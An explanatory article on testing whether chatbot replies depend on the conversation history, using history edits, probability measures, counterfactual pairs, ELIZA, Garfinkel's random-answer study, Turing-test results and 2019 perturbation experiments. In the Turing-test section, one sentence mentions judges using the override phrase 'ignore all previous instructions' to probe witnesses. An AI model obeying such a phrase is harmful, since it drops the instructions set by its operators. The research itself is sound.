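# Testing whether a model's replies depend on what was said to it

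## How a change to the conversation can reveal whether a reply depends on it

To test for context dependence, researchers change an earlier part of a conversation with a chatbot or language model and check whether the reply changes as it should. For example, a person writes "I love tennis" and the machine answers "That's nice." The same answer would fit a remark about sailing, a promotion or a new kitchen. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* and say the answer would suit dozens of contexts. The exchange alone therefore doesn't show whether the word "tennis" affected the reply.

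To show how well such answers can score, the same team built GenericBot, a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowd workers labelled 70% of its replies to 1,477 short conversations sensible in context, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the period. When the workers also judged whether each reply was specific to its conversation, GenericBot scored zero and DialoGPT 39%. GenericBot's replies depend only on whether the last message is a question. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, reported that neural models also tended to produce "I don't know" and similar safe replies regardless of the input. They blamed the training objective, which favours the most likely reply, and a safe reply is fairly likely after almost any message.

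From here on, a *turn* is one message in a conversation, from the user or the model. The *history* is all the turns before the message that the model now has to answer. A *generic reply* would fit almost any conversation. *Context dependence* is how much a reply would have differed if the history had been different. *Context insensitivity* is the failure in which the reply stays the same although a change in the history calls for a different one. Some changes don't call for a different reply. For example, if a user asks for the product of 12 and 12, the answer should be 144 whatever came before.

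Context dependence is therefore a fact about two conversations, and normally only one of them takes place. The experimenter has to supply the other.

### Four ways to change the history

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) published 273 test conversations in *MultiChallenge* in which the last message is hard to answer well without the earlier ones. In one, the user asks for an Italian restaurant in Chicago for dinner with a girlfriend and mentions in passing that she has nut allergies. Later the user asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, with all ingredients listed. The team deliberately avoided mentioning nuts in this request. The grader checks whether any of the recipes contains nuts.

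That check alone doesn't show whether the reply depends on the allergy, because many desserts contain no nuts anyway, and a model that suggests panna cotta to everybody would pass. To find out whether the allergy affected the choice, a tester has to run the request again after a different history. There are four common ways to make one. Suppose for simplicity that the user mentions the allergy and asks for the recipe three turns later.

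A *shuffle* changes the order of the turns, or of the words within them. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) did this with small dialogue models. If only the turns move, the allergy is still in the text and a careful reader would still leave out the nuts, so an unchanged recipe is not a fault. A shuffle reveals little unless the order carries some meaning. If the user first mentions the allergy and then writes that a doctor has ruled it out, reversing those two messages should reverse the advice. Evidence from training fits this. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) shuffled the turns of training dialogues and found that consistency across turns suffered mainly in the 20% of dialogues whose later turns depended most on earlier ones.

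A *swap* replaces part or all of the history with text from another conversation. In a full swap, the recipe request might follow a conversation about repairing a bicycle. One operation in *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) is a partial swap, in which each earlier utterance has a 30% chance of being replaced by one from elsewhere in the dataset. The model still receives ordinary conversational text, but the replacement text is unrelated to the request.

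*Ablation* removes part of the history or replaces it with an empty placeholder. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, removed everything before the final user message. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, removed only the model's own replies and kept all the user's messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced each of the model's replies with the single word "Acknowledged" so that the speakers still alternated. In the recipe conversation, the obvious ablation is to delete the remark about the allergy.

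The most delicate change is a *one-fact edit*, such as replacing "nut allergies" with "egg allergies" and leaving every other word as it was. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*, two conversations that differ in one stated fact and therefore call for different replies. No single answer should be right in both. A model that always recommends fruit sorbet, for example, would be right both times without taking account of either allergy, because sorbet contains neither nuts nor eggs. One remedy is to have the user's last message offer a choice between almond biscuits, which contain no eggs, and meringues, which contain no nuts. Only the meringues are safe with the nut allergy, and only the biscuits are safe with the egg allergy.

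### Measuring the difference

The most direct measure needs no new reply at all. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole reply. Researchers can therefore take one fixed reply y, leave the current message u alone, and compare the original history h with the changed history h′:

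log p(y|h,u) − log p(y|h′,u)

A positive value means the original history made the reply more probable. With natural logarithms, a value of 2.3 means the reply is ten times as probable after h as after h′. The difference between the nut and egg conversations should be close to zero for "I hope she enjoys it!" and large for "Make the meringues, since the biscuits contain almonds".

The first term alone is a poor guide to dependence because a token can be highly probable with or without the history. *Human-like informative conversations* (2021) gives the possessive "'s" as an example. Subtracting the second term makes names that only the history supplies stand out from such tokens. When h′ is empty, the difference estimates *pointwise mutual information*, which *PMIScore* (2026) uses to measure dialogue engagement. *PMIScore* defines it for two texts x and y as log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]. This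 equals log p(y|x) − log p(y), which measures how much more probable y becomes once x is given. Li and colleagues proposed in 2015 that conversation models use mutual information instead of plain likelihood as their objective. "I don't know" gains little under this objective because it is already probable without the history.

Machine translation researchers have developed this measure in the most detail, to test whether a system uses the sentences before the one it is translating. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, averaged the difference over a test set. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the measure to single sentences and words, which makes it possible to find which words depend on context. Fernandes and colleagues used the same model for both terms of the difference, because two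 models that differ in design or training would give different probabilities for reasons unrelated to context. They also varied the number of earlier sentences during training, down to none, so that the model would be used to input without context. As a check, they looked at German pronouns that a translator can choose correctly only from earlier sentences. The measure tended to be higher where context turned a wrong choice into a right one, though the correlation was moderate, at about 0.37.

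*Perplexity* restates the same information per token. It measures how badly a model predicts a text: lower is better, and 1 is the minimum. For a reply of m tokens it is

PPL(y|h,u) = exp(−(1/m) log p(y|h,u))

so that

log PPL(y|h′,u) − log PPL(y|h,u) = (1/m) [log p(y|h,u) − log p(y|h′,u)]

Dividing by m can hide a large change in the probability of one token. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 30, and only the token that names the safe dessert depends on the history. If that token becomes ten times less probable after the change, the bracket is 2.3, the right-hand side is 0.115, and perplexity rises from 30 to about 34. A reader of the table would take this for a small effect, even though the girlfriend's safety depends on that token.

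Both measures concern a reply that someone else has picked, often from a human conversation. To learn what a model would write itself, researchers generate replies after each history and compare them. The crudest method compares wording. Tannenbaum divided the number of distinct words that two answers share by the number that occur in either, and subtracted the result from one. Answers with and without the history differed by 0.71, where 0 means the same set of words and 1 means none in common. But two recipes for the same meringues may share few words, while "contains nuts" and "contains no nuts" share most of their words and have opposite meanings. Where there is a right answer, a task score avoids this problem by checking, for example, whether the recipe contains nuts or a sum is correct. Where there is none, researchers fall back on quality ratings from people, an *LLM judge* (a language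 model that grades another model's replies) or a *reward model* (a model that gives a reply a numerical score, for use in training or selecting replies).

A reply can change while its judged quality stays almost the same. Tannenbaum, of the firm Aiso, took 180 real conversations and had a model answer the last message once with the full history, once with no history, and once with a summary of the history of at most 160 words. A second model marked each answer from 0 to 4 and decided whether the answers differed materially, meaning in a way that could change what the user does, such as a different recommendation or a broken constraint. Without the history, 44.7% of answers differed materially from the full-history answer, and the average mark fell by 0.49. With the summary, 30.8% of answers still differed materially, although the average mark was only 0.01 lower than with the full history.

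Each reply is marked on its own, and different replies can deserve the same mark, as a good meringue recipe and a good sorbet recipe do. Averaging hides further differences, because the full-history answer beat the summary answer in 11.4% of cases and lost to it in 8.5%, and these nearly cancel in the mean. Code is a clearer example because tests can settle whether it works. In the experiments behind *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), repeated runs of one model produced 6 to 11 different programs per experiment, all fully correct.

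A mark can also miss a failure. Şenol ran 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track something like a budget or a stock of goods. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. An automatic measure of coherence, based on contradictions between successive steps of the model's reasoning, fell far less. Replies that use a wrong running total can still be consistent with one another.

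### Two runs of the same conversation

Tannenbaum generated one answer per condition and acknowledges this as a limitation. A model often gives two different replies to the same input, so some of the 44.7% and the 30.8% would have appeared even if the history had stayed the same. This variation between replies to the same conversation is called *resampling noise*.

A model can reply differently to the same prompt because it usually draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token and repeat itself word for word, but in practice it may not. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when a prompt was repeated exactly at temperature 0, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and about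 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run of either model gave a new answer. *GYROval* (2026) recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0. After the lab changed the software so that a reply no longer depended on how many requests the machine processed together, all 1,000 were identical. The number and version of the graphics processors can also alter replies, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a tiny rounding difference in an early token can change the course of a long chain of reasoning.

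The remedy is to measure the noise and compare the effect with it. In this invented example, two models are asked to choose between almond biscuits and meringues. Each answers ten times after the history with the nut allergy, ten times after the version with the egg allergy, and ten more times after the original nut allergy history.

| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy, first ten replies: recommend meringues | 9 | 7 |
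| Nut allergy, second ten replies: recommend meringues | 8 | 8 |
| Egg allergy, ten replies: recommend meringues | 2 | 7 |
| Average word distance, first nut replies against second nut replies | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average word distance, first nut replies against egg replies | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Model A's recommendation shifts by seven replies in ten when the allergy changes and by one in ten when nothing changes. If the allergy made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 in ten against 2 in ten would occur about once in 180 such experiments. A split of 6 against 4 would not be evidence of an effect, because chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about two times in three. Model B recommends meringues to most people whatever their allergy. Its word distance of 0.61 in the bottom row looks like a large change on its own, but B's replies differ by 0.60 even when nothing changes.

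Extra runs matter even more when researchers select striking cases. Li, Li and colleagues edited single replies in old conversations, chose the edit with the largest effect on the final score in each of 60 conversations, and ran it twice more at temperature 0. In 43 cases (71.7%), all three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, hurt or did nothing. The largest effects in a first run are partly due to chance, so they should shrink somewhat when the edits are rerun. For a subset of conversations, the team added a stricter comparison by regenerating the later replies with nothing edited, to separate the effect of the edit from the variation caused by rerunning.

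### Pair accuracy

Model B in the table is right 7 times out of 10 after the nut allergy and 3 times out of 10 after the egg allergy. Its overall accuracy of 50% looks like partial success, even though its replies don't depend on the allergy. *Pair accuracy*, the share of counterfactual pairs in which both replies are right, reveals this problem.

Suppose a responder ignores the history and recommends meringues with probability q. It is right with probability q in the conversation where meringues are the right answer and 1 − q in the one where biscuits are, so its average accuracy on single items is always (q + 1 − q)/2, or 50%. To get a pair right, it must recommend each in the correct conversation, and if its replies are independent, the chance of that is q(1 − q). A responder that always gives the same answer (q = 0 or 1) scores 0% on pairs. One that flips a coin (q = ½) scores 25%, the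 highest score for any q. Model B, at q = 0.7, would score 21%. Model A, which is right 90% of the time after one history and 80% after the other, would score 72%.

Counting only complete successes predates its use on conversations. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) defines the method for bundles, which are sets of nearly identical questions with different answers. A bundle can be any size, and a model gets credit only if it answers every question in it correctly. If the bundles are pairs, a model that answers 58% of individual questions correctly could get anywhere from 16% to 58% of pairs right, depending on how often two errors fall in the same pair.

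Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, report both figures for conversations in which the user mentions two values for the same thing and a closing remark settles which one now applies. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right on 58.0% of single items and 25.8% of pairs, and the pair score is about what coin flips would achieve. Qwen-7B was right on 43.4% of items and 2.7% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one reply right in 81% of pairs, which is twice the difference between its two scores. This pattern is typical of a model that picks the same value in both versions, and it is hard to see from the item score alone.

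### What to check in any such test

If a reply stays the same when the history is changed or removed, that counts against the model only if the message needed the history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that 36.4% of user messages in the real multi-turn chats they examined were *self-contained turns*, which can be answered well without the history. The mix of messages can therefore affect a result as much as the choice of model does. Tannenbaum used one model and one procedure throughout his experiment, and removing the history materially changed 68.5% of answers in a commercial collection of conversations but 35.4% in PRISM, a public one. Sorting the messages in advance is hard. Tannenbaum used a rule based on features such as referring words and constraints that the user had not repeated, but 31.0% of answers still changed among the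 messages it rated least dependent. Either the rule missed real dependence or a good part of that 31% is resampling noise, and one answer per condition is not enough to separate the two.

Whether a message refers to the history directly or indirectly also matters. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, gives an example with a system that stores facts from earlier conversations and retrieves them later. The system answered a direct query correctly, but when an indirect query brought up macarons, its reply failed to apply the user's tree-nut allergy. With the allergy directly in its input, the underlying model warned that French macarons contain almond flour. The memory system would have passed a test with only direct questions.

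If the words of every turn are in random order, a changed reply may reflect only the strangeness of the input, which would confuse a person too. Scrambling is more informative when the reply does not change, because this shows that the model was making little use of the information destroyed. Sankar and colleagues used scrambling this way. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) avoids the strangeness by training some models on shuffled dialogues from the start. Their average perplexity was within 2 points of that of models trained on ordered dialogues, so the order had contributed little. One-fact edits mostly avoid the problem because the edited text still reads normally, but it is worth having people check. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes small edits to test questions that changed the right answers. Team members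 who had not written the edits answered both versions. Their score fell from 94.3 to 93.9 on film reviews and from 95.2 to 88.4 on one reading test, so part of any model's loss on that reading test may come from harder questions.

Finally, the meaning of a difference in replies depends on what the changed conversation is compared with. Comparing it with a rerun of the unchanged conversation controls for resampling noise but not for length. Deleting earlier turns shortens the input and moves the remaining text to new positions, and either change could affect the reply regardless of what the deleted turns contained. In Şenol's comparison, GPT-4o-mini solved 43 of 48 maths problems when its earlier replies were missing and 33 when they were present. For this reason, he does not attribute the whole gap to the content of those replies.

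A *length-matched control* deals with this by replacing the removed text with text of the same length that lacks its content. Li, Li and colleagues tried it on 264 conversations. Replacing the model's earlier replies with a single "Acknowledged" raised the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.069, and repeating the word to fill the original length raised it by 0.068. This suggests that shortening the input did not cause the improvement. However, a page of "Acknowledged" is unnatural text, and the team matched the number of words, whereas models process tokens. Real but irrelevant sentences could be used instead. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) compares translations made with the correct context against translations made with random context, and credits a system with using the context only if the correct one gives a different result. For the recipe request,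 that would mean comparing the reply after the conversation about the allergy with the reply after an equally long conversation about the bicycle.

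## ELIZA and Garfinkel's random answers: why people find sense in replies

People can find replies apt even when someone had set those replies before the conversation began. This makes their judgment an unreliable test of whether the replies took account of what they said, though asking them is easier than running the conversation twice with the right controls.

### Ten students and a list of random answers

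The sociologist Harold Garfinkel demonstrated this with ten undergraduates, as he recounts in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (2019), the full text of a 1959 conference paper. The students heard that a psychiatry department was looking for alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student described a personal problem over an intercom to a "counselor" in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom, taped some comments, plugged the intercom back in and asked the next question.

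The counselor was an experimenter who read out a series of answers chosen in advance using a table of random numbers. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same series. Garfinkel printed two sessions in full. One student was Jewish and worried about his father's view of his non-Jewish girlfriend, and the other was failing physics. They received the same first nine answers (the questions are shortened here).

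| | Student with the girlfriend | Physics student | Answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should I go on dating her? | Should I change my major? | No |
| 2 | Should I talk to my father again? | Can I get a physics degree? | Yes |
| 3 | If he agrees without meaning it, should I still date her? | Can I improve my study habits? | Yes |
| 4 | Should my mother then talk to him? | Do I have enough incentive? | Yes |
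| 5 | Should I tell her about the trouble at home? | Can I study at home? | No |
| 6 | If we marry, should I ask her to convert? | Should I study at school every evening? | No |
| 7 | Could we raise children in a neutral religion? | Should I go to the library? | Yes |
| 8 | Should we move away from our parents? | Can I develop good enough study habits? | No |
| 9 | Should we tell the children about this, or not? | Can I still get the degree? | No |

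The table amounts to a full swap, since each answer stayed the same after a different conversation. Neither student noticed this. The first was surprised by the third answer and decided that the counselor perhaps didn't know his father well enough. His ninth question offered two alternatives, and "no" doesn't indicate which one, but he took it to mean that the children should know and said he agreed. The physics student was told that he could get his degree and improve his habits, and a few minutes later that he could do neither. He accepted the later answers, asked whether he should quit school, was told "yes", and concluded that it was "rather foolish" to go on working for a degree.

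All ten students got through the session without difficulty and talked afterwards about the advice they had received. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counselor had learned more in the meantime, that he had changed his mind, that he didn't know the problem well enough, or that they had phrased the question badly. Some suspected a trick, but the suspicion faded if the answers made good sense, especially when they agreed with what the student already thought. The students were intensely chagrined when they learned of the deception.

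None of the students had come with a fixed list of questions. Each chose the next question based on the last answer, so the answers influenced the questions but not the other way around. This is enough to make a transcript coherent, and a later reader may credit the counselor with coherence that came from the student.

A student could have exposed the trick by asking the same question several times. If each answer is a coin flip, a repeat contradicts the first answer half the time, and five repeats would all match it in only one session in 32. But people rarely repeat a question word for word. The physics student came close when he asked about the degree again, but by then he had been told that he couldn't improve his study habits, which gave him a reason for the different answer.

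The experiment's format made it easy to find sense in random answers, because both "yes" and "no" fit any yes-or-no question, whereas a random sentence would usually be off the subject. Garfinkel also reports what students "typically" did and gives few counts. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) studied his work on early chatbots in *Machine Down*. They report that participants in his yes-no experiments, which began in 1946, were often more satisfied with random answers, and they attribute this to the extra work people put into making sense of them. The experiment with the ten students can't support that comparison, because nobody in it received considered advice.

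### How ELIZA produces a reply

Garfinkel's answers did not depend at all on what people said. The replies of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966, do depend on what the user types, in a way simple enough to follow completely. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that he chose this role because, if a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has some purpose in asking. The role therefore excuses the program's ignorance. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never meant to invent a chatbot and wanted a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret such conversations.

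Suppose the user types "You are very helpful", an example from Weizenbaum's paper.

1. The program scans the message for *keywords* and finds "you". If it found several, it would use the one with the highest rank. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for example, "everybody" can outrank "I". During the scan it also exchanges "you" and "I", which turns the message into "I are very helpful".
2. Each keyword has a list of *decomposition rules*, which are patterns for splitting the message. The first one here is (0 I remind you of 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It doesn't match. The second, (0 I are 0), does, and it splits the message into four pieces: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
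3. Each decomposition rule has its own list of *reassembly rules*, which are templates for the reply. The first is "What makes you think I am 4", where 4 stands for the fourth piece. The program prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".
4. The program records which template it has used. The next time the same pattern matches, it takes the next template, and it returns to the first when it has used them all.

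If the message contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see". These are generic replies, like GenericBot's.

ELIZA discards each message after replying to it, with one exception, which Weizenbaum calls the memory. When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a message, the program also stores a transformed copy of that message, such as "Earlier you said your" followed by the user's own words. Later, if a message has no keyword and a counter is in the right state, the program prints the oldest stored remark and deletes it. In the paper's sample conversation, the user writes early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types the word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here.

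### Changing an ELIZA conversation

ELIZA's rules determine how it would respond to a shuffle, a swap, an ablation or a one-fact edit, so no experiment is needed to find out.

Changes to the last message have a large effect on the reply. If the user types "unhelpful" instead of "helpful", the reply contains "unhelpful" too. If the words are reordered, as in "helpful very are you", the pattern (0 I are 0) no longer matches and the program uses another rule. But the program ignores what the words mean. "Thanks, a great help" means much the same as "You are very helpful", yet it lacks the word "you", so the reply would probably be a stock remark. The program may also ignore part of the message, because once it has found a keyword, it deletes everything after the next comma or full stop. "You are very helpful, but my father died this morning" would still get the reply "What makes you think I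 am very helpful".

Changing earlier turns has little effect on ELIZA's reply as long as the last message contains a keyword. ELIZA fills its template with words from the last message, and the history determines only which template it uses. Shuffling the earlier turns usually doesn't change the template, because each pattern has still matched the same number of times. Swapping or ablating turns can change that count, which can produce a differently worded question about the same phrase.

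The memory matters more when the last message has no keyword. Ablating the whole history would make the reply to "Bullies" a stock remark. Swapping in a conversation about a bicycle might make it "Earlier you said your chain keeps slipping". Shuffling the history could change which stored remark comes first, and a one-fact edit changing the boyfriend to a brother would put the brother into the reply.

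ELIZA can therefore appear to pass a test that checks only whether a reply changes. If a user writes "My girlfriend has a nut allergy" and later asks "Almond biscuits or meringues?", the program might print "Earlier you said your girlfriend has a nut allergy". With the other half of the counterfactual pair, it would print "egg allergy" instead. The reply follows the edit but recommends neither dessert, so pair accuracy would be zero. ELIZA's replies depend on the user's wording but not on its meaning. Weizenbaum knew this, and gave the example of a user who mentions being unmarried and later speaks of his wife. An improved version, he wrote, should infer that the user is perhaps widowed or divorced. The 1966 program would apply the same rules to "I am married" and "I am not married", and neither statement would affect its reply to a later remark about the wife.

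### Two readings of the ELIZA effect

Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some users that ELIZA wasn't human. Even office workers who knew it was a program wanted time alone with it. People later used the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because its replies seem apt.

On one reading, the effect is a mistake about the machine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1995 that superficial tricks with syntax had persuaded people that ELIZA understood them and even sympathised, and he compared the effect to a virus that keeps mutating. Weizenbaum himself wrote in 1976 of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". If that is right, explaining how the program works should end the effect, as Weizenbaum expected in 1966.

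Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, thought that users were doing what people do in any conversation. He thought the program supplies only half of each exchange, and the user supplies the other half by treating the program's turn as a response to their own. His colleague Harvey Sacks similarly held that each turn displays an understanding of the one before. In 1969 Garfinkel tried supplying almost nothing to LYRIC, a similar program in Los Angeles, typing little more than "Uh", "Well" and rows of dots. Eisenmann and colleagues reproduce the printout, in which LYRIC's replies include "I understand perfectly. Tell me more" and "Have you always felt that way?", either of which could seem attentive to a user who had typed more.

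Garfinkel's reading accounts better for the office workers, who knew they were typing to a program. It also fits Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that the knowledge and insight users attribute to the program are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". But the first reading is right that Garfinkel's students were wrong to believe their questions had affected the answers, however much sense they made of the answers. Neither reading gives any reason to treat a user's sense of being understood as evidence that the replies depend on context.

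### ELIZA in the Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and has to tell whether a person or a machine is replying. ELIZA now serves as a baseline in such tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that ELIZA passed as human in 22% of online games, slightly more often than GPT-3.5 at 20%. The best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, and people passed in 66%.

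In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) then ran a stricter version in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and picks the human. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and paid online participants. They instructed some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang.

| Machine | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
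|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Judges recognized ELIZA as a program most of the time, and more often when they had more time. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it received the whole conversation as input for every reply and ELIZA kept almost none of it. The two could hardly have scored alike if the judges had been measuring context dependence. Judges most often mentioned linguistic style when explaining their choices. The persona instructions, which mainly changed the manner of the replies, raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%.

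Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of verdicts, many of them because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Jones and Bergen accept that some judges may have been inattentive, but reasons like this suggest that gullibility doesn't explain the whole figure. A more general complaint is that people are too easily fooled for the Turing test to mean much. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces this complaint to Weizenbaum's reinterpretation of the test and argues that the complaint fails on a close reading of Turing's 1950 paper.

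*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a newer test in Finnish, found judges no better at picking out a language model. Of the final verdicts in 36 games, 47% were correct, 44% were wrong and 8% were undecided. Of the assessments judges gave during the games, 24% were undecided. As the judges became more willing to decide, both right and wrong verdicts became more common.

The judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. It isn't clear whether these moves helped or whether better judges tended to use them. Small talk was far more common, occurring in 61% of games, but a judge learns little from it because a generic reply usually fits. A nonsense message calls for a different reply from an ordinary one, so the judge can see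 whether the reply changes.

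## Shuffling and deleting the history of small dialogue models, 2019

Unlike a judge in a Turing test, who can vary only the next message, a researcher with access to the model can also change everything before it and measure the effect on the reply. Sankar and colleagues did this with small dialogue models in 2019. Later work reused their list of changes and their premise that a model makes little use of information if destroying it has no effect.

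### Ten changes to four kinds of conversation

Five of the changes affect whole turns. The team shuffled the turns, reversed their order, deleted the first one, deleted the last one, or deleted all but the last. The other five affect the words inside every turn. The team shuffled the words, reversed them, deleted 30% at random, deleted all nouns, or deleted all verbs. The last turn is the message that the model has to answer, so keeping only that turn removes the whole history, and shuffling the words scrambles the current message along with the earlier ones. The team trained the models on intact conversations and made one change at a time, only during testing.

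Two of the datasets contain chat. DailyDialog has 13,000 everyday conversations with an average of 7.9 turns, and Persona Chat has 10,900 conversations between crowd workers who each play a character. The other two involve a task. In MutualFriends, two partners compare the attributes of their friends to find the one friend they have in common. The bAbI dataset has 1,000 synthetic dialogues about booking a restaurant.

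On each dataset, the team trained three two-layer models. The first was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size, so it has to fit the whole conversation into its final state before it starts the reply. The second was an LSTM with attention, which can also look back at its state after each earlier word. The third was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which uses attention throughout.

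The measure was the rise in perplexity of the reply in the dataset, usually one that a person had written.

In the paper's example, a customer asks a shop assistant for Chinese-style clothing and says he wants to buy a silk coat. The assistant shows him some and mentions that they are all handmade. The LSTM with attention replies "How much is it?", and it gives the same reply when the words of every turn are shuffled. The example is meant to show that the model is insensitive to word order, but a person who saw "buy", "silk", "coat" and "handmade" in any order might well ask the price too.

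### Where the models reacted

This table shows how much six of the ten changes raised perplexity, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset and model | Original perplexity | Only last turn kept | Last turn deleted | Turns shuffled | Turns reversed | Words shuffled | Nouns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, LSTM | 32.90 | 1.70 | 5.08 | 3.35 | 4.04 | 3.37 | 1.06 |
| DailyDialog, LSTM with attention | 29.65 | 4.76 | 4.84 | 2.54 | 3.31 | 2.82 | 2.22 |
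| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | 3.28 | 2.43 | 0.82 | 1.25 | 0.15 | 2.60 |
| Persona Chat, LSTM | 43.24 | 3.27 | 6.10 | 6.29 | 13.11 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| Persona Chat, LSTM with attention | 42.90 | 4.44 | 5.58 | 6.70 | 11.61 | 2.03 | 1.20 |
| Persona Chat, transformer | 40.78 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| MutualFriends, LSTM | 14.17 | 1.44 | 0.76 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| MutualFriends, LSTM with attention | 10.60 | 32.13 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 2.35 | 3.28 |
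| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | 20.11 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 1.50 |
| bAbI, LSTM | 1.28 | 1.31 | 4.28 | 43.61 | 40.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| bAbI, LSTM with attention | 1.06 | 9.14 | 6.75 | 41.21 | 34.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| bAbI, transformer | 1.07 | 4.06 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Word order hardly affected the transformer. On Persona Chat, shuffling the words of every turn raised its perplexity from 40.78 to 40.79. The LSTMs were much more sensitive to the order of the turns, and reversing the turns on Persona Chat raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by 13.11. The LSTM with attention was the most sensitive model in 24 of the 40 combinations of dataset and change, and the transformer in only 6. Sankar and colleagues concluded that most changes had tiny effects and that the models used far less information than was available to them.

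However, a small rise in perplexity can be a large change if the original perplexity was low. Shuffling the turns of the bAbI dialogues raised the transformer's perplexity by only 0.38, compared with 43.61 for the plain LSTM. But the transformer's original perplexity was 1.07, which means that it typically gave each token of the reply a probability of 93%, and the shuffle lowered this to 69%. Reversing the turns of Persona Chat raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by 13.11, which is a slightly smaller rise in proportion, and lowered its typical probability from 2.3% to 1.8%.

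The conclusion holds better for chat than for tasks when the increase in perplexity is measured as a percentage. On DailyDialog and Persona Chat, perplexity rose by less than 10% in 44 of the 60 combinations of model and change to the history, compared with 26 of 60 on MutualFriends and bAbI.

MutualFriends is the clearest exception. With only the last turn, the perplexity of the LSTM with attention rose by 32.13, to four times its original value, and the transformer's nearly tripled, so both models clearly depended on the history. Yet shuffling the words raised the transformer's perplexity by only 0.07, probably because the earlier turns mention names and attributes that reappear in the reply, and a shuffle doesn't remove them. The transformer seems to have used the words in the history but not their order. The plain LSTM's perplexity rose by only 1.44 without the history, but it predicted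 replies worse than the other two even with the full history, so it had probably learned to use little from earlier turns.

The bAbI figures show that a large rise can also mislead. Shuffling the turns raised the plain LSTM's perplexity by 43.61, while deleting all but the last turn raised it by only 1.31, even though shuffling keeps every turn. One reason is that the message the model has to answer may no longer come last, but deleting that message raised perplexity by only 4.28. Much of the 43.61 is therefore probably due to the unfamiliar order, since the model had never seen a booking with its steps out of sequence.

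### Training on shuffled conversations

*Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) avoids such confusion by training models on shuffled conversations. It trained LSTMs, LSTMs with attention and transformers on DailyDialog, once with the turns in order and once with the turns shuffled. Some models had about 14 million parameters and were trained from scratch, while others had about 70 million and were first trained on Wikipedia articles. All of them then had to predict replies in ordered conversations.

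Shuffled training raised perplexity by 1.5 to 3.1 points in the six comparisons. The average increase was 2.15 points, slightly more than the "less than 2 points" given in the paper's text. The team calls the increase minor, but in the largest case perplexity rose from 16.5 to 19.6, which makes a 15-token reply about 13 times less probable.

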